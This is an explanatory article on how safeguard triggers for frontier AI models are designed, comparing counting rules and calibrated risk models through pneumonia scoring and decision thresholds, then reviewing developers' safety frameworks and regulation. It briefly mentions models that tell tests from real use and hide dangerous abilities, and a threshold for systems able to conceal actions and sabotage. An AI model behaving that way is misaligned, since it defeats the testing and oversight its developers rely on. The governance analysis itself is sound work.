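# Counting rules and calibrated risk models as triggers for AI safeguards

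## What are counting rules and calibrated models, and what does a trigger do?

In AI safety, a trigger is the condition that makes a safeguard due once someone judges that it holds. Companies that build the most capable AI models have promised stronger safeguards for models that become dangerous enough, and such a promise can't be kept or broken until it has a trigger. One of the two main designs is a counting rule, which fires when a preset number of signs, criteria or tests is positive. The other uses a statistical model to estimate the probability of harm and fires when that probability is too high. The model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often harm actually occurs. Doctors have used both designs for decades to decide who needs a hospital bed, and researchers have measured how often each goes wrong.

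Suppose a developer has just trained a new AI model. It did well on a written virology exam, failed about half of a set of laboratory planning tasks, and gave a small group of novices some help in a trial. The developer has to decide whether the model needs safeguards, but none of these results gives a clear answer. Safeguards also have drawbacks, because a filter that blocks dangerous biology questions also blocks some students and researchers, and tighter security slows the staff down.

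Several companies were in roughly this position in 2025. They released new models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, although nobody had shown that the models were dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which describes these releases, calls the wider problem the "evidence dilemma": early action can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

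### A pneumonia score and a regression model

A family doctor who sees an adult with pneumonia has a similar problem on a smaller scale, since most such patients recover at home and a few die. NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for England's health service, advises the doctor to combine clinical judgement with a score called CRB-65. The patient gets one point each for new confusion, a respiratory rate of 30 breaths a minute or more, low blood pressure (systolic under 90 mmHg, or diastolic 60 or less), and an age of 65 or over. NICE puts the risk of death within 30 days at under 1% for a score of 0, between 1% and 10% for 1 or 2, and above 10% for 3 or 4. A 70-year-old with new confusion but normal breathing and blood pressure scores 2.

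A regression model can use the same signs without reducing each one to a yes or a no. Jones, Jones and colleagues (2014), in *Validating hospital admission criteria for decision support in pneumonia*, tested one called eCURB on 2,308 patients from seven emergency departments in Utah. It uses the signs of CURB-65, the hospital version of the score, which adds a blood test for urea. But eCURB takes the measurements as continuous values and gives each its own weight. The usual form of such a model is a logistic regression:

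$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots)}}$$

Here the $x$ values are the patient's measurements, the $b$ values are weights that statisticians fit to past patients' records, and $p$ is the probability of death. Respiratory rates of 31 and 45 each add one point to the CRB-65 score, but a regression on the measured rate gives different probabilities for the two.

A regression that outputs a percentage is not necessarily calibrated, even though the percentage looks more exact than a score of 2. Someone has to check the predictions against outcomes, for example that about 10% of the patients given a 10% risk of death die.

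### Ranking cases well and getting the probabilities wrong

The table below shows 1,000 invented patients, grouped by how many of four signs they have. Two invented risk models, A and B, each assign every group a probability of death.

| Signs present | Patients | Deaths | Risk from model A | Risk from model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 5 | 1% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 300 | 15 | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 150 | 45 | 30% | 6% |
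| 3 or 4 | 50 | 35 | 70% | 14% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | | |

Suppose a counting rule sends everyone with two or more signs to hospital. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases that a trigger catches. This rule catches 80 of the 100 patients who die, so its sensitivity is 80%. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that a trigger leaves alone. The rule leaves 780 of the 900 survivors at home, so its specificity is about 87%. If the hospital lowers the threshold to one sign, sensitivity rises to 95% and specificity falls to 55%.

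Real scores show the same trade-off. Kwok, Loke and colleagues (2013), in *Risk Prediction Models for Mortality in Community-Acquired Pneumonia*, compared 20 published models and found that the more sensitive ones tended to be less specific. They also cite a survey in which emergency physicians wanted a rule for respiratory illness to have a sensitivity of about 97%. The most sensitive tool in the review, a 20-item index, reached at most 90%.

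Discrimination is how well a score ranks dangerous cases above harmless ones, whatever the threshold. The standard measure is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who survived, with ties counting as half. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. The score in the table has an AUC of 0.88. In Utah, Jones and colleagues found an AUC of 0.83 for eCURB and 0.78 for CURB-65, so keeping the measured values and weighting them improved the ranking somewhat.

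Models A and B put the patients in the same order, so both have an AUC of 0.88, but every probability from model B is a fifth of the true rate. Model B's probabilities add up to 20 expected deaths among the 1,000 patients, when 100 died. A doctor who admits everyone with a predicted risk of 10% or more would admit 200 patients under model A, including 80 of the 100 who died. Under model B, the same doctor would admit 50 patients, including 35 of those who died. Forty-five more people would therefore die at home under model B, a difference the AUC doesn't measure.

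Researchers often don't check for this fault. *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients*, a systematic review of scores that hospitals use to spot patients who are getting worse, covered 84 validation studies. Of these, 69 assessed discrimination and only 15 assessed calibration.

CRB-65 ranks patients much more reliably than it predicts how many will die. *New perspectives on community-acquired pneumonia in 388 406 patients* (Ewig et al., 2009) found that 2.4% of hospital patients in Germany in the lowest risk class died, 13.4% in the middle class and 34.4% in the highest. The order matches NICE's, but the lowest two figures are above NICE's bands of under 1% and 1% to 10%. Neither source is mistaken, because NICE's figures are for patients who go to a doctor's surgery and the German ones are for people already ill enough to be in hospital.

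A likelihood ratio is how many times likelier a test result is in a dangerous case than in a harmless one. Ebell, Walsh and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-analysis of Calibration, Discrimination, and Stratum-Specific Likelihood Ratios*, estimated it at 0.13 for a CRB-65 score of 0, 1.3 for a score of 1 or 2, and 5.6 for a score of 3 or 4, using the better studies of patients whom doctors could treat either at home or in hospital. Multiplying the starting odds by the ratio gives new odds, which can be converted to a probability, so an accurate probability requires an accurate starting rate. If 4% of all pneumonia patients die, the starting odds are 4 to 96, or about 0.042. A score of 3 or 4 raises the odds to 0.23, a probability of 19%, and a score of 0 lowers the probability to 0.5%. Among the German inpatients, 14% died, and with that starting rate a score of 0 means a risk of about 2%, close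 to the 2.4% that Ewig and colleagues observed.

### The measurement, the line and the action

People who argue about a "threshold" are often arguing about different things. In the case of CRB-65, the score is a measurement, a score of 2 is a cutoff that someone chose, and referral to hospital is the action tied to that cutoff. Each can change or be wrong independently of the others.

Guidelines that use the same four signs set different thresholds. Ebell and colleagues describe British Thoracic Society guidance under which doctors should consider hospital for a score of 1 or more. NICE suggests considering referral from a score of 2, and for a score of 1 it offers options ranging from care by the family doctor to hospital. A healthy-looking 68-year-old with pneumonia, who scores 1 for age, therefore reaches the British Thoracic Society threshold but not the NICE one.

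Actions also differ in strength. "Consider referral" leaves the doctor considerable discretion. NICE's *Pneumonia* (2025) attaches a stricter action to its counting rule for discharge. Hospitals should not routinely discharge an adult who has had two or more of seven listed findings in the past 24 hours, such as a fast heart rate or an inability to eat without help. The guideline as a whole is still not mandatory, and professionals remain responsible for their own decisions.

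With AI models, the measurement is usually the weakest of the three parts. A test result depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability, and weak elicitation can make a capable model look harmless. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Even a very cautious line doesn't help if the tests miss the ability in question. A developer can also game any of the three parts, which means changing the inputs, the test or the definition to get the wanted result without changing the underlying danger. For instance, the developer could reword the line after seeing the score.

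The principled place to set a trigger on a probability is the action threshold, the probability above which acting is better than not acting, given how bad each kind of error would be. The Utah hospitals' criteria recommended admission at an eCURB risk of 5% or more, though two other findings could also justify it. A count has no such natural threshold, because deciding whether two signs are enough requires knowing what risk two signs imply.

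### Stating a risk and prescribing an action

A prognostic model estimates a risk and leaves the decision to the reader. A clinical decision rule is a tested rule that recommends an action based on a few patient findings. The literature review *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* credits Reilly and Evans with the usual terms, "assistive" for tools that give a probability without recommending an action and "directive" for tools that recommend a test or treatment.

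This distinction is separate from the one between counting and calculating. CRB-65 is a count, but it comes with probabilities of death. A regression model becomes a directive rule when someone picks cut-points on its output and ties care to them. *Knowledge translation of prediction rules* describes this step. One team can build both forms from the same data. In *Medicines Optimisation Assessment Tool (MOAT)*, Geeson, Wei and Franklin (2017) planned a regression model to find the hospital patients most at risk from problems with their medicines, along with a simplified score for everyday use. They proposed to judge the model on calibration and discrimination, and the score on sensitivity and specificity. That makes sense, because people will use the model for its probabilities and the score for yes-or-no decisions.

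Many researchers expect tools that recommend an action to change doctors' decisions more than tools that only give a probability. That is plausible, though *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* reports hardly any direct evidence for it. The case for specifying an action is clearer for public promises, because a developer that publishes a risk estimate without a threshold and an action tied to it hasn't committed to doing anything.

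### How AI developers use these ideas

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on severe risks from its most capable models. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Its core is usually an if-then commitment, a promise to apply given safeguards if a model reaches a given capability. The "if" part is most often a capability threshold, a described level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. The *Issue Brief* on thresholds from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. A risk threshold is instead a stated maximum for the probability or expected amount of harm. Aviation regulators, for example, set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Some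 frameworks also take into account the computing power used in training, which the Forum considers useful at best as a first filter.

These categories only partly match the medical ones. A capability threshold describes a level of ability in words. It becomes a counting rule when the developer decides in advance which tests, and how many of them, will show that a model has reached that level. Otherwise, the decision rests on someone's overall judgement. A risk threshold needs a probability, and is of little use unless that probability is roughly calibrated. The Forum accepts that risk thresholds have the most direct link to harm, and says capability thresholds are popular because they are easier to measure.

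### Why compare with medicine

Pneumonia is close to an ideal case for testing a trigger, because there are many patients and deaths are known within 30 days. Kwok and colleagues found 20 models, dating back to 1987, of which 14 had been tested at least once on new patients. For CRB-65 alone, Ebell and colleagues pooled 29 studies with 1,089,009 patients. They found an AUC of 0.74 and a ratio of observed to expected deaths of 1.04, which is good calibration on average, with large differences between studies. With this much data, researchers can tell when a rule misses people or gives wrong probabilities in a new place, and can measure the size of the error.

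The medical evidence is also incomplete, because treatment changes the outcome that the score was meant to predict. Jones and colleagues could not tell how patients whom doctors had admitted against their criteria would have fared at home. An AI safeguard that works would similarly prevent the harm that would have shown it was needed.

But the main difference is that AI catastrophes have no outcome record. The Frontier Model Forum lists the lack of historical data, along with the possibility of failures that nobody has seen before, among the reasons why setting risk thresholds is much harder for AI than for aviation. In the table of invented patients, every figure for sensitivity, specificity, discrimination and calibration depended on the column of deaths, and for AI models and the worst harms that column is empty. A developer can count how many tests a model passed and write down a probability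 of disaster, but cannot yet check either against a list of models that did and did not cause one.

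## How do AI developers now decide that safeguards are due?

In late 2026, most developers of the most capable AI models use judgement to decide when safeguards are due. They describe a dangerous ability in advance, test the model, and then have senior staff rule on whether it fits the description. The triggers in use range from purely numerical rules to estimates of risk, with capability thresholds that experts judge in between. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, started fairly close to numerical rules in 2023 and has since moved a long way towards estimates of risk.

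### From preset tests to an affirmative case

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, first proposed "responsible scaling policies", as OpenAI acknowledges in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026). Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. A year later, Holden Karnofsky set out the general case for such commitments in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In his main example, if a model can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must ensure that consumers cannot easily get that help. People who disagree about how soon AI will be dangerous can still agree on a promise like this, since the developer has to do little unless the ability appears.

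Anthropic's 2023 policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. If a model exceeded a stated capability, such as enough skill in biology to help someone make a weapon, the policy called for the next level. In announcing the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) says the original described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because safeguards for models several generations away were hard to specify.

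Anthropic's 2023 tests were closer to a counting rule than anything it uses today. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company originally relied on evaluations that it specified beforehand and its board approved. It also set numbers for the testing, with 1% of compute for elicitation and a sixfold buffer to allow for progress between tests.

Anthropic gave up this design in October 2024. Its reasons were that fixed tests might miss new risks or trigger safeguards well before any real danger, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Safeguards were now due unless staff could make an affirmative case that a model fell well short of each threshold, whereas a preset test requires none until a score crosses the threshold. But outsiders can't check whether such a case is good enough in the way they can check a score against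 a published figure.

In the same revision, in October 2024, Anthropic stopped automatically requiring stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive without human help. That ability then prompted only more testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic had concluded that, at the level it first chose, the ability didn't justify ASL-3 safeguards.

Judging the risk also proved hard. Anthropic reports that its models came to pass most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity". It applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution in May 2025, but found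 that its uncertainty was a weak argument for asking other companies or governments to act.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened with a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Readers took this to mean that the company would pause if it couldn't build the safeguards in time. In version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed this wording and the promise to pause that it implied.

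Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer stops to build safeguards while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its influence and its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that some of the later safeguards may be impossible for one company. It cites the research organisation RAND, which describes its highest security standard for AI models, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to make compliance easy, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

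Anthropic now has two lists of measures for each threshold: those it plans to take whatever its competitors do, and those it thinks the whole industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risk low. The lists differ most for the threshold at which AI takes over AI research. The industry list includes security that would hold against well-resourced attackers and controls that bind even a company's chief executive. Anthropic's own list includes ambitious security research projects, logs of all critical development work, tests of how its models behave, and published reports. Anthropic therefore has to do a good deal of work when a model reaches this threshold, but it does not have to reach the level of protection it recommends.

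Anthropic also dropped its fixed safety levels, at least for future models. It found a list of required controls "overly rigid" and now sets out what a developer would have to argue, and about which attackers. A company that has passed a threshold should make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument.

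Anthropic sets out its arguments about overall risk in Risk Reports, which it has promised to publish every three to six months. For each kind of threat, staff assess the risk that remains after safeguards, discuss whether a model has crossed a threshold, and explain whether the benefits justify going ahead. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead. If the case for doing so depends heavily on other companies' models being just as dangerous, the board and a separate oversight trust must also approve. Outside review is required only when a report both covers a model past the AI research threshold and omits information a safety researcher would need to judge the risk, but the trust can request a review at any time.

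These reports come closer to estimating risk than the old policy did, but they express their estimates largely in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a chapter on misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The chapter is a chain of claims, including that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" and that harm from some other sources is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Nobody can test the calibration of "very unlikely" without first agreeing which probabilities it covers.

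Anthropic still promises in an appendix to delay, but under narrower conditions. If it has, or will soon have, a model past the AI research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay as needed to match their safety. Both commitments now also depend on facts about competitors, which Anthropic can't establish by testing its own model. It expects that it often won't have enough information to tell whether either commitment applies.

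### The case for and against the change

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund assess the restructuring for GovAI, an AI governance research centre. Their first reaction was rather negative, but it became more positive as they studied the details. They mainly worry that Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks now that the pause commitment is gone. Breaking that commitment would have brought scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. Anthropic will attract much less attention if it admits in a report that the risk is high and defends the release anyway. Actually pausing would also have shown the world that the company took the danger seriously.

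Williams and Freund also object that many companies modelled their policies on Anthropic's and may now weaken them without adding any of the new reporting. They add that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. They think it could have made more promises that don't depend on what competitors do, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for releases above a certain capability. And if competition is the problem, they think Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

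But the old promise was weaker than it sounded. A footnote in the original policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless rival. The second version extended this exception to cases where any developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, admits in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that people could easily think Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", although it could always revise the policy. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely. They prefer an open statement of what the company will do to a promise it wouldn't keep, and note that Anthropic lowered none of the safeguards already in place. They also value Anthropic's reports on models it uses internally but hasn't released. No other leading developer covers such models in as structured a way.

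Their judgement seems fair on honesty, but the loss is larger when measured against the purpose of a trigger. Crossing a threshold was at least supposed to stop something under the old policy, whereas now it mostly obliges the company to explain itself. An explanation protects people only if somebody outside the company reads it and is able to object. Williams and Freund also mention Anthropic's argument that the old policy discouraged it from declaring a threshold reached because the consequences were so burdensome.

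### Anthropic's four thresholds

Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. It has four thresholds.

The first threshold concerns known chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such a weapon and use it, with potentially catastrophic damage. For models that reach this threshold, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, including classifiers, which are smaller models that block dangerous requests and answers.

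The second covers new weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more. Anthropic asks whether a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom perhaps a few hundred exist. It compares this with what the team could have done using the best AI models of 2023. Without that fixed date, each new model would be compared with the help already available from the last one, and the threshold would keep rising.

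The third threshold depends on how a model is deployed as well as on what it can do. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity to act on their own and conceal what they are doing. Such a system meets the threshold if it could *plausibly* carry out sabotage that made a later catastrophe much more likely. A developer could therefore reach this threshold by giving an existing model more access, without training a new one.

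The fourth is the most numerical and concerns AI that automates research and development, though for now Anthropic applies it only to research on AI itself. A model meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). The alternative is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which requires that Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate and that automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase.

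Twice the rate means two years of progress in one year. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power for training triples and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these have the effect of a ninefold increase in computing power. Two such years multiply:

$$9 \times 9 = 9^2 = 81$$

The threshold is an 81-fold increase in effective computing power in a year, which means doubling about every 1.9 months instead of the normal 3.8. An 18-fold increase would fall well short. Anthropic points out that doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

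To meet the threshold, progress must be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed over at least three generations of models without such help. Suppose that a shortage of chips would have cut progress to threefold a year, but AI tools keep it at ninefold. That meets the first condition, because ninefold is two years of threefold progress in one ($3^2 = 9$). But if the fastest observed rate was also ninefold, the second condition requires 81-fold, so the threshold isn't met. Anthropic chose this result deliberately in July because it wants to detect AI progress that feeds on itself and speeds up, and in this example AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere.

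Anthropic's threshold for AI research has precise figures but an unstable definition. The 2025 policy had two such thresholds, and a model would reach the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Version 3.0 merged them into a single test of whether a model could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Anthropic revised that test in April and again in July, and says that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The words "or expect" leave room for judgement too. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 2026 company filing in which Anthropic declared the threshold met because of what it expected from future models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had already judged it plausible that models from July were past the threshold.

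### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels in each of three areas. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, while a model at the Critical level creates an unprecedented route to severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

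| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production cycle of a threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important security flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal |
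| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving each OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Outperforms human research scientists, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model before release. For a Critical model, it requires them during development, and it promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough. Like Anthropic, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model with weaker protections. It may do so only if the change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor.

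Both companies define runaway AI research partly by its speed, but one sets the figure at five times the normal pace and the other at double. If progress is ninefold in a normal year, as in Anthropic's example, five years of progress in one would be an increase of $9^5$, or about 59,000-fold. Two companies with identical models and measurements could therefore disagree about whether they had crossed the most serious threshold in their policies.

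OpenAI reaches a decision in two stages, and the first resembles a counting rule. OpenAI gives each automated test an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability level. Staff compile the results for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior employees. If no score crosses its threshold, the group may conclude that the model is below the capability level and stop there. Otherwise it can conclude that the model has reached the level or ask for a deeper investigation, for example by outside experts or in a laboratory. The group uses "holistic judgment" about all the evidence, including how far to trust the tests, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

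The preset scores are therefore useful mainly for ruling a capability out. OpenAI explains in its governance framework that some tests can help do this, but that passing them doesn't show that a model has the capability. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over the threshold because it couldn't rule the capability out. Low scores matter a great deal, since a model that does badly on the automated tests may never be examined more closely.

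In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, it promised to "evolve" the framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), eleven days after deciding that its upcoming model Astra might have critical cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of the framework dated back to 2023. OpenAI kept using the High and Critical levels after the announcement. It applied the Critical level to Astra in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still sorts tests into High and Critical.

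### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add "expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is a term used in risk thresholds for the probability of harm multiplied by its size. But the level has no number, so in practice experts decide whether a model's abilities fit the description. DeepMind uses numbers earlier, as "alert thresholds" on tests, to warn staff when a model may be getting close to the level.

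xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has set the clearest numerical limits. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with a biological weapon. It also required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a public benchmark that tests whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise treats as true. Anyone with the test questions could check either figure, and the results would leave little room for dispute.

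However, these limits measure something different from the other companies' thresholds. The share of dangerous questions that a model answers depends on how well its safeguards work. A very capable model with good refusal training would pass, and so would a weak model that declines to answer but knows nothing useful. xAI can use the limit to detect failing safeguards, but not to judge whether the model was dangerous enough to need them. The MASK limit is also lenient, since a model could be dishonest in 49% of the test cases and still meet it.

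### What the law requires

Two sets of rules now require large developers to have triggers of some kind. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Measure 4.1 requires a company that signs the code to define tiers of risk for each serious danger. The tiers must be measurable and based on a model's capabilities, and they may also include risk estimates. At least one tier must be above the model's present level, so that the company can't run out of thresholds. The company may use other criteria for dangers that tiers don't suit.

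California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they set and assess thresholds for capabilities that could cause a catastrophe. Developers choose the thresholds themselves, so one with vague thresholds can comply as long as it describes them and follows its framework.

OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to meet both sets of rules, alongside the older Preparedness Framework. The new framework has three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over a model, while its approach to harmful manipulation is still exploratory. Its top two tiers for cyberattacks and weapons repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical descriptions almost word for word. However, its threshold for serious harm is much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident,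 so an accident that killed 200 people would count under the new framework but might not under the older one.

OpenAI also says that it estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The tiers describe what a model can do and give examples, but they contain no probabilities. This is enough under the EU code, which allows risk estimates but does not require them.

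Among these four developers, only xAI uses a purely numerical rule as a trigger, and it applies to a model's behaviour with safeguards in place. OpenAI and Google DeepMind use preset scores as a first filter and leave the decision to people. Anthropic uses the most exact calculation, but it covers one of four thresholds and includes an expectation about the future. None has tied a safeguard to a published probability of harm, so none uses a calibrated model as its trigger.

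## What is lost when signs of danger are counted and not weighed?

A developer that counts positive tests gives each one the same weight, even if one is much stronger evidence of danger than the rest. This can do almost no harm or a lot. Medical statisticians can measure the harm, but their method starts with the threshold for triggering safeguards, not with the tests. Nobody can tell whether a trigger fires too often without first deciding how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed danger.

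### Where to draw the line

Pauker and Kassirer worked out in 1975 how likely a disease has to be before treatment is worthwhile. Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi, in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, list the assumptions of this threshold model: the patient either has one particular illness or doesn't, an effective treatment exists, and the doctor has to choose while still unsure. A developer is in the same position when it has to decide about safeguards without knowing whether its new AI model is dangerous.

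Let $p$ be the probability that the model is dangerous. The derivation, which Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) set out in *The threshold model revisited*, gives a value to each of the four possible results. With safeguards, the value is $U_1$ if the model is dangerous and $U_2$ if it is harmless. Without them, it is $U_3$ if the model is dangerous and $U_4$ if it is harmless. Safeguards are the better choice on average when

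$$pU_1 + (1-p)U_2 > pU_3 + (1-p)U_4$$

Write $B = U_1 - U_3$ for the benefit of acting on a dangerous model, and $H = U_4 - U_2$ for the harm of acting on a harmless one. The condition becomes $pB > (1-p)H$, or

$$p > \frac{H}{H+B}$$

The right-hand side is the action threshold, and it depends only on the ratio of $B$ to $H$. If safeguards on a dangerous model do nine times as much good as safeguards on a harmless model do harm, the threshold is 10%. If they do 99 times as much good, it is 1%. The Utah hospitals' 5% threshold for pneumonia implies a ratio of 19. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains that a 5% threshold means leaving a case untreated is 19 times worse than treating someone unnecessarily.

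Doctors can discuss this ratio directly. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, use the example of ADNEX, a statistical model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons often choose a more advanced operation if the probability is 10% or more, so they accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a woman with cancer. Clinicians from different countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40%, equivalent to accepting between 19 and 1.5 unnecessary operations per cancer. Clinicians who agreed on a patient's probability of cancer could therefore still disagree about which operation she should have.

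The benefit $B$ also depends on how well the safeguard works. If a filter prevents only half the harm it should, $B$ halves and a threshold of 1% rises to about 2%. A developer with weak safeguards therefore has less reason to apply them, but more reason to improve them or hold the model back. If the developer can run another test before deciding, it needs two thresholds, one for testing further and one for acting without another test, as Pauker and Kassirer showed in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980).

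Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that it is easy to count an event twice in this formula. Doctors can do this if they define a disease by the event that treatment is meant to prevent, such as a second blood clot, and include the clot in both the probability and the values. They should instead take the patient's predisposition as given, and treat if the risk of a clot is greater than the harm of treatment divided by the share of clots it prevents. If a drug caused serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevented 80% of clots, and both events were equally bad, the threshold for treatment would be a 2.5% risk of a clot. A developer can avoid the mistake by defining a "dangerous" model as one that has a harmful ability, and allowing for the chance that nobody misuses it when estimating $B$.

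### The ratio behind a counting rule

A counting rule implies a ratio of this kind even if its designers never thought about one. Among the 1,000 invented pneumonia patients in the first section, 5% of those with one sign died, as did 30% of those with two. A doctor who admits patients with two signs but not those with one is acting as if the action threshold were between 5% and 30%. That makes sense only if sending home a patient who will die is between 2.3 and 19 times as bad as admitting one who would have recovered. A doctor who thinks sending home a patient who will die is 50 times as bad should admit patients with one sign too.

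The implied ratio also changes with the setting. If deaths were ten times rarer, two signs would mean a much lower risk, and a rule that still required two signs would make sense only for someone who worried far more about missed cases.

Setting a target for sensitivity doesn't avoid the problem. Van Calster and colleagues discuss the demand that a test find at least 90% of cancers, which has no basis in decision theory, though it sounds reasonable. The same target can require very different thresholds, depending on how common the cancer is and how many false alarms the test produces. A developer could likewise promise to catch 95% of dangerous models without knowing whether catching the last few was worth the extra false alarms.

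### Five tests for one model

Suppose 10% of new models are dangerous and a developer has five tests. Tests A to D are fairly weak. Each is positive for 80% of dangerous models and 40% of harmless ones. Test E is positive for 60% of dangerous models but only 2% of harmless ones. Assume for now that the tests are independent within each group, dangerous or harmless, so that one test's result doesn't help predict another's.

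A positive result on one of the weak tests has a likelihood ratio of 80/40, or 2, and a negative result has one of 20/60, or 1/3. For test E the ratios are 30 and about 0.408. The starting odds are 1 to 9. If A, B and C are positive and the other two are negative, the odds become

$$\frac{1}{9} \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 \times \frac{1}{3} \times 0.408 \approx 0.121$$

which is a probability of 10.8%. If only A and E are positive, the odds are about 0.247 and the probability is 19.8%. The table gives the probability for every possible pattern.

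| Positive tests among A to D | Probability of danger if E is negative | Probability of danger if E is positive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06% | 4.0% |
| 1 | 0.33% | 19.8% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 59.7% |
| 3 | 10.8% | 89.9% |
| 4 | 42.0% | 98.2% |

Suppose the developer adds safeguards whenever at least three of the five tests are positive. This rule catches 91.1% of dangerous models and gives a false alarm for 18.6% of harmless ones. But it adds safeguards when only A, B and C are positive, where the probability of danger is 10.8%, and not when only A and E are positive, where it is 19.8%. No action threshold can justify both decisions. Acting at 10.8% makes sense only if a miss is at least 8.3 times as bad as a false alarm, while not acting at 19.8% makes sense only if a miss is at most about 4 times as bad.

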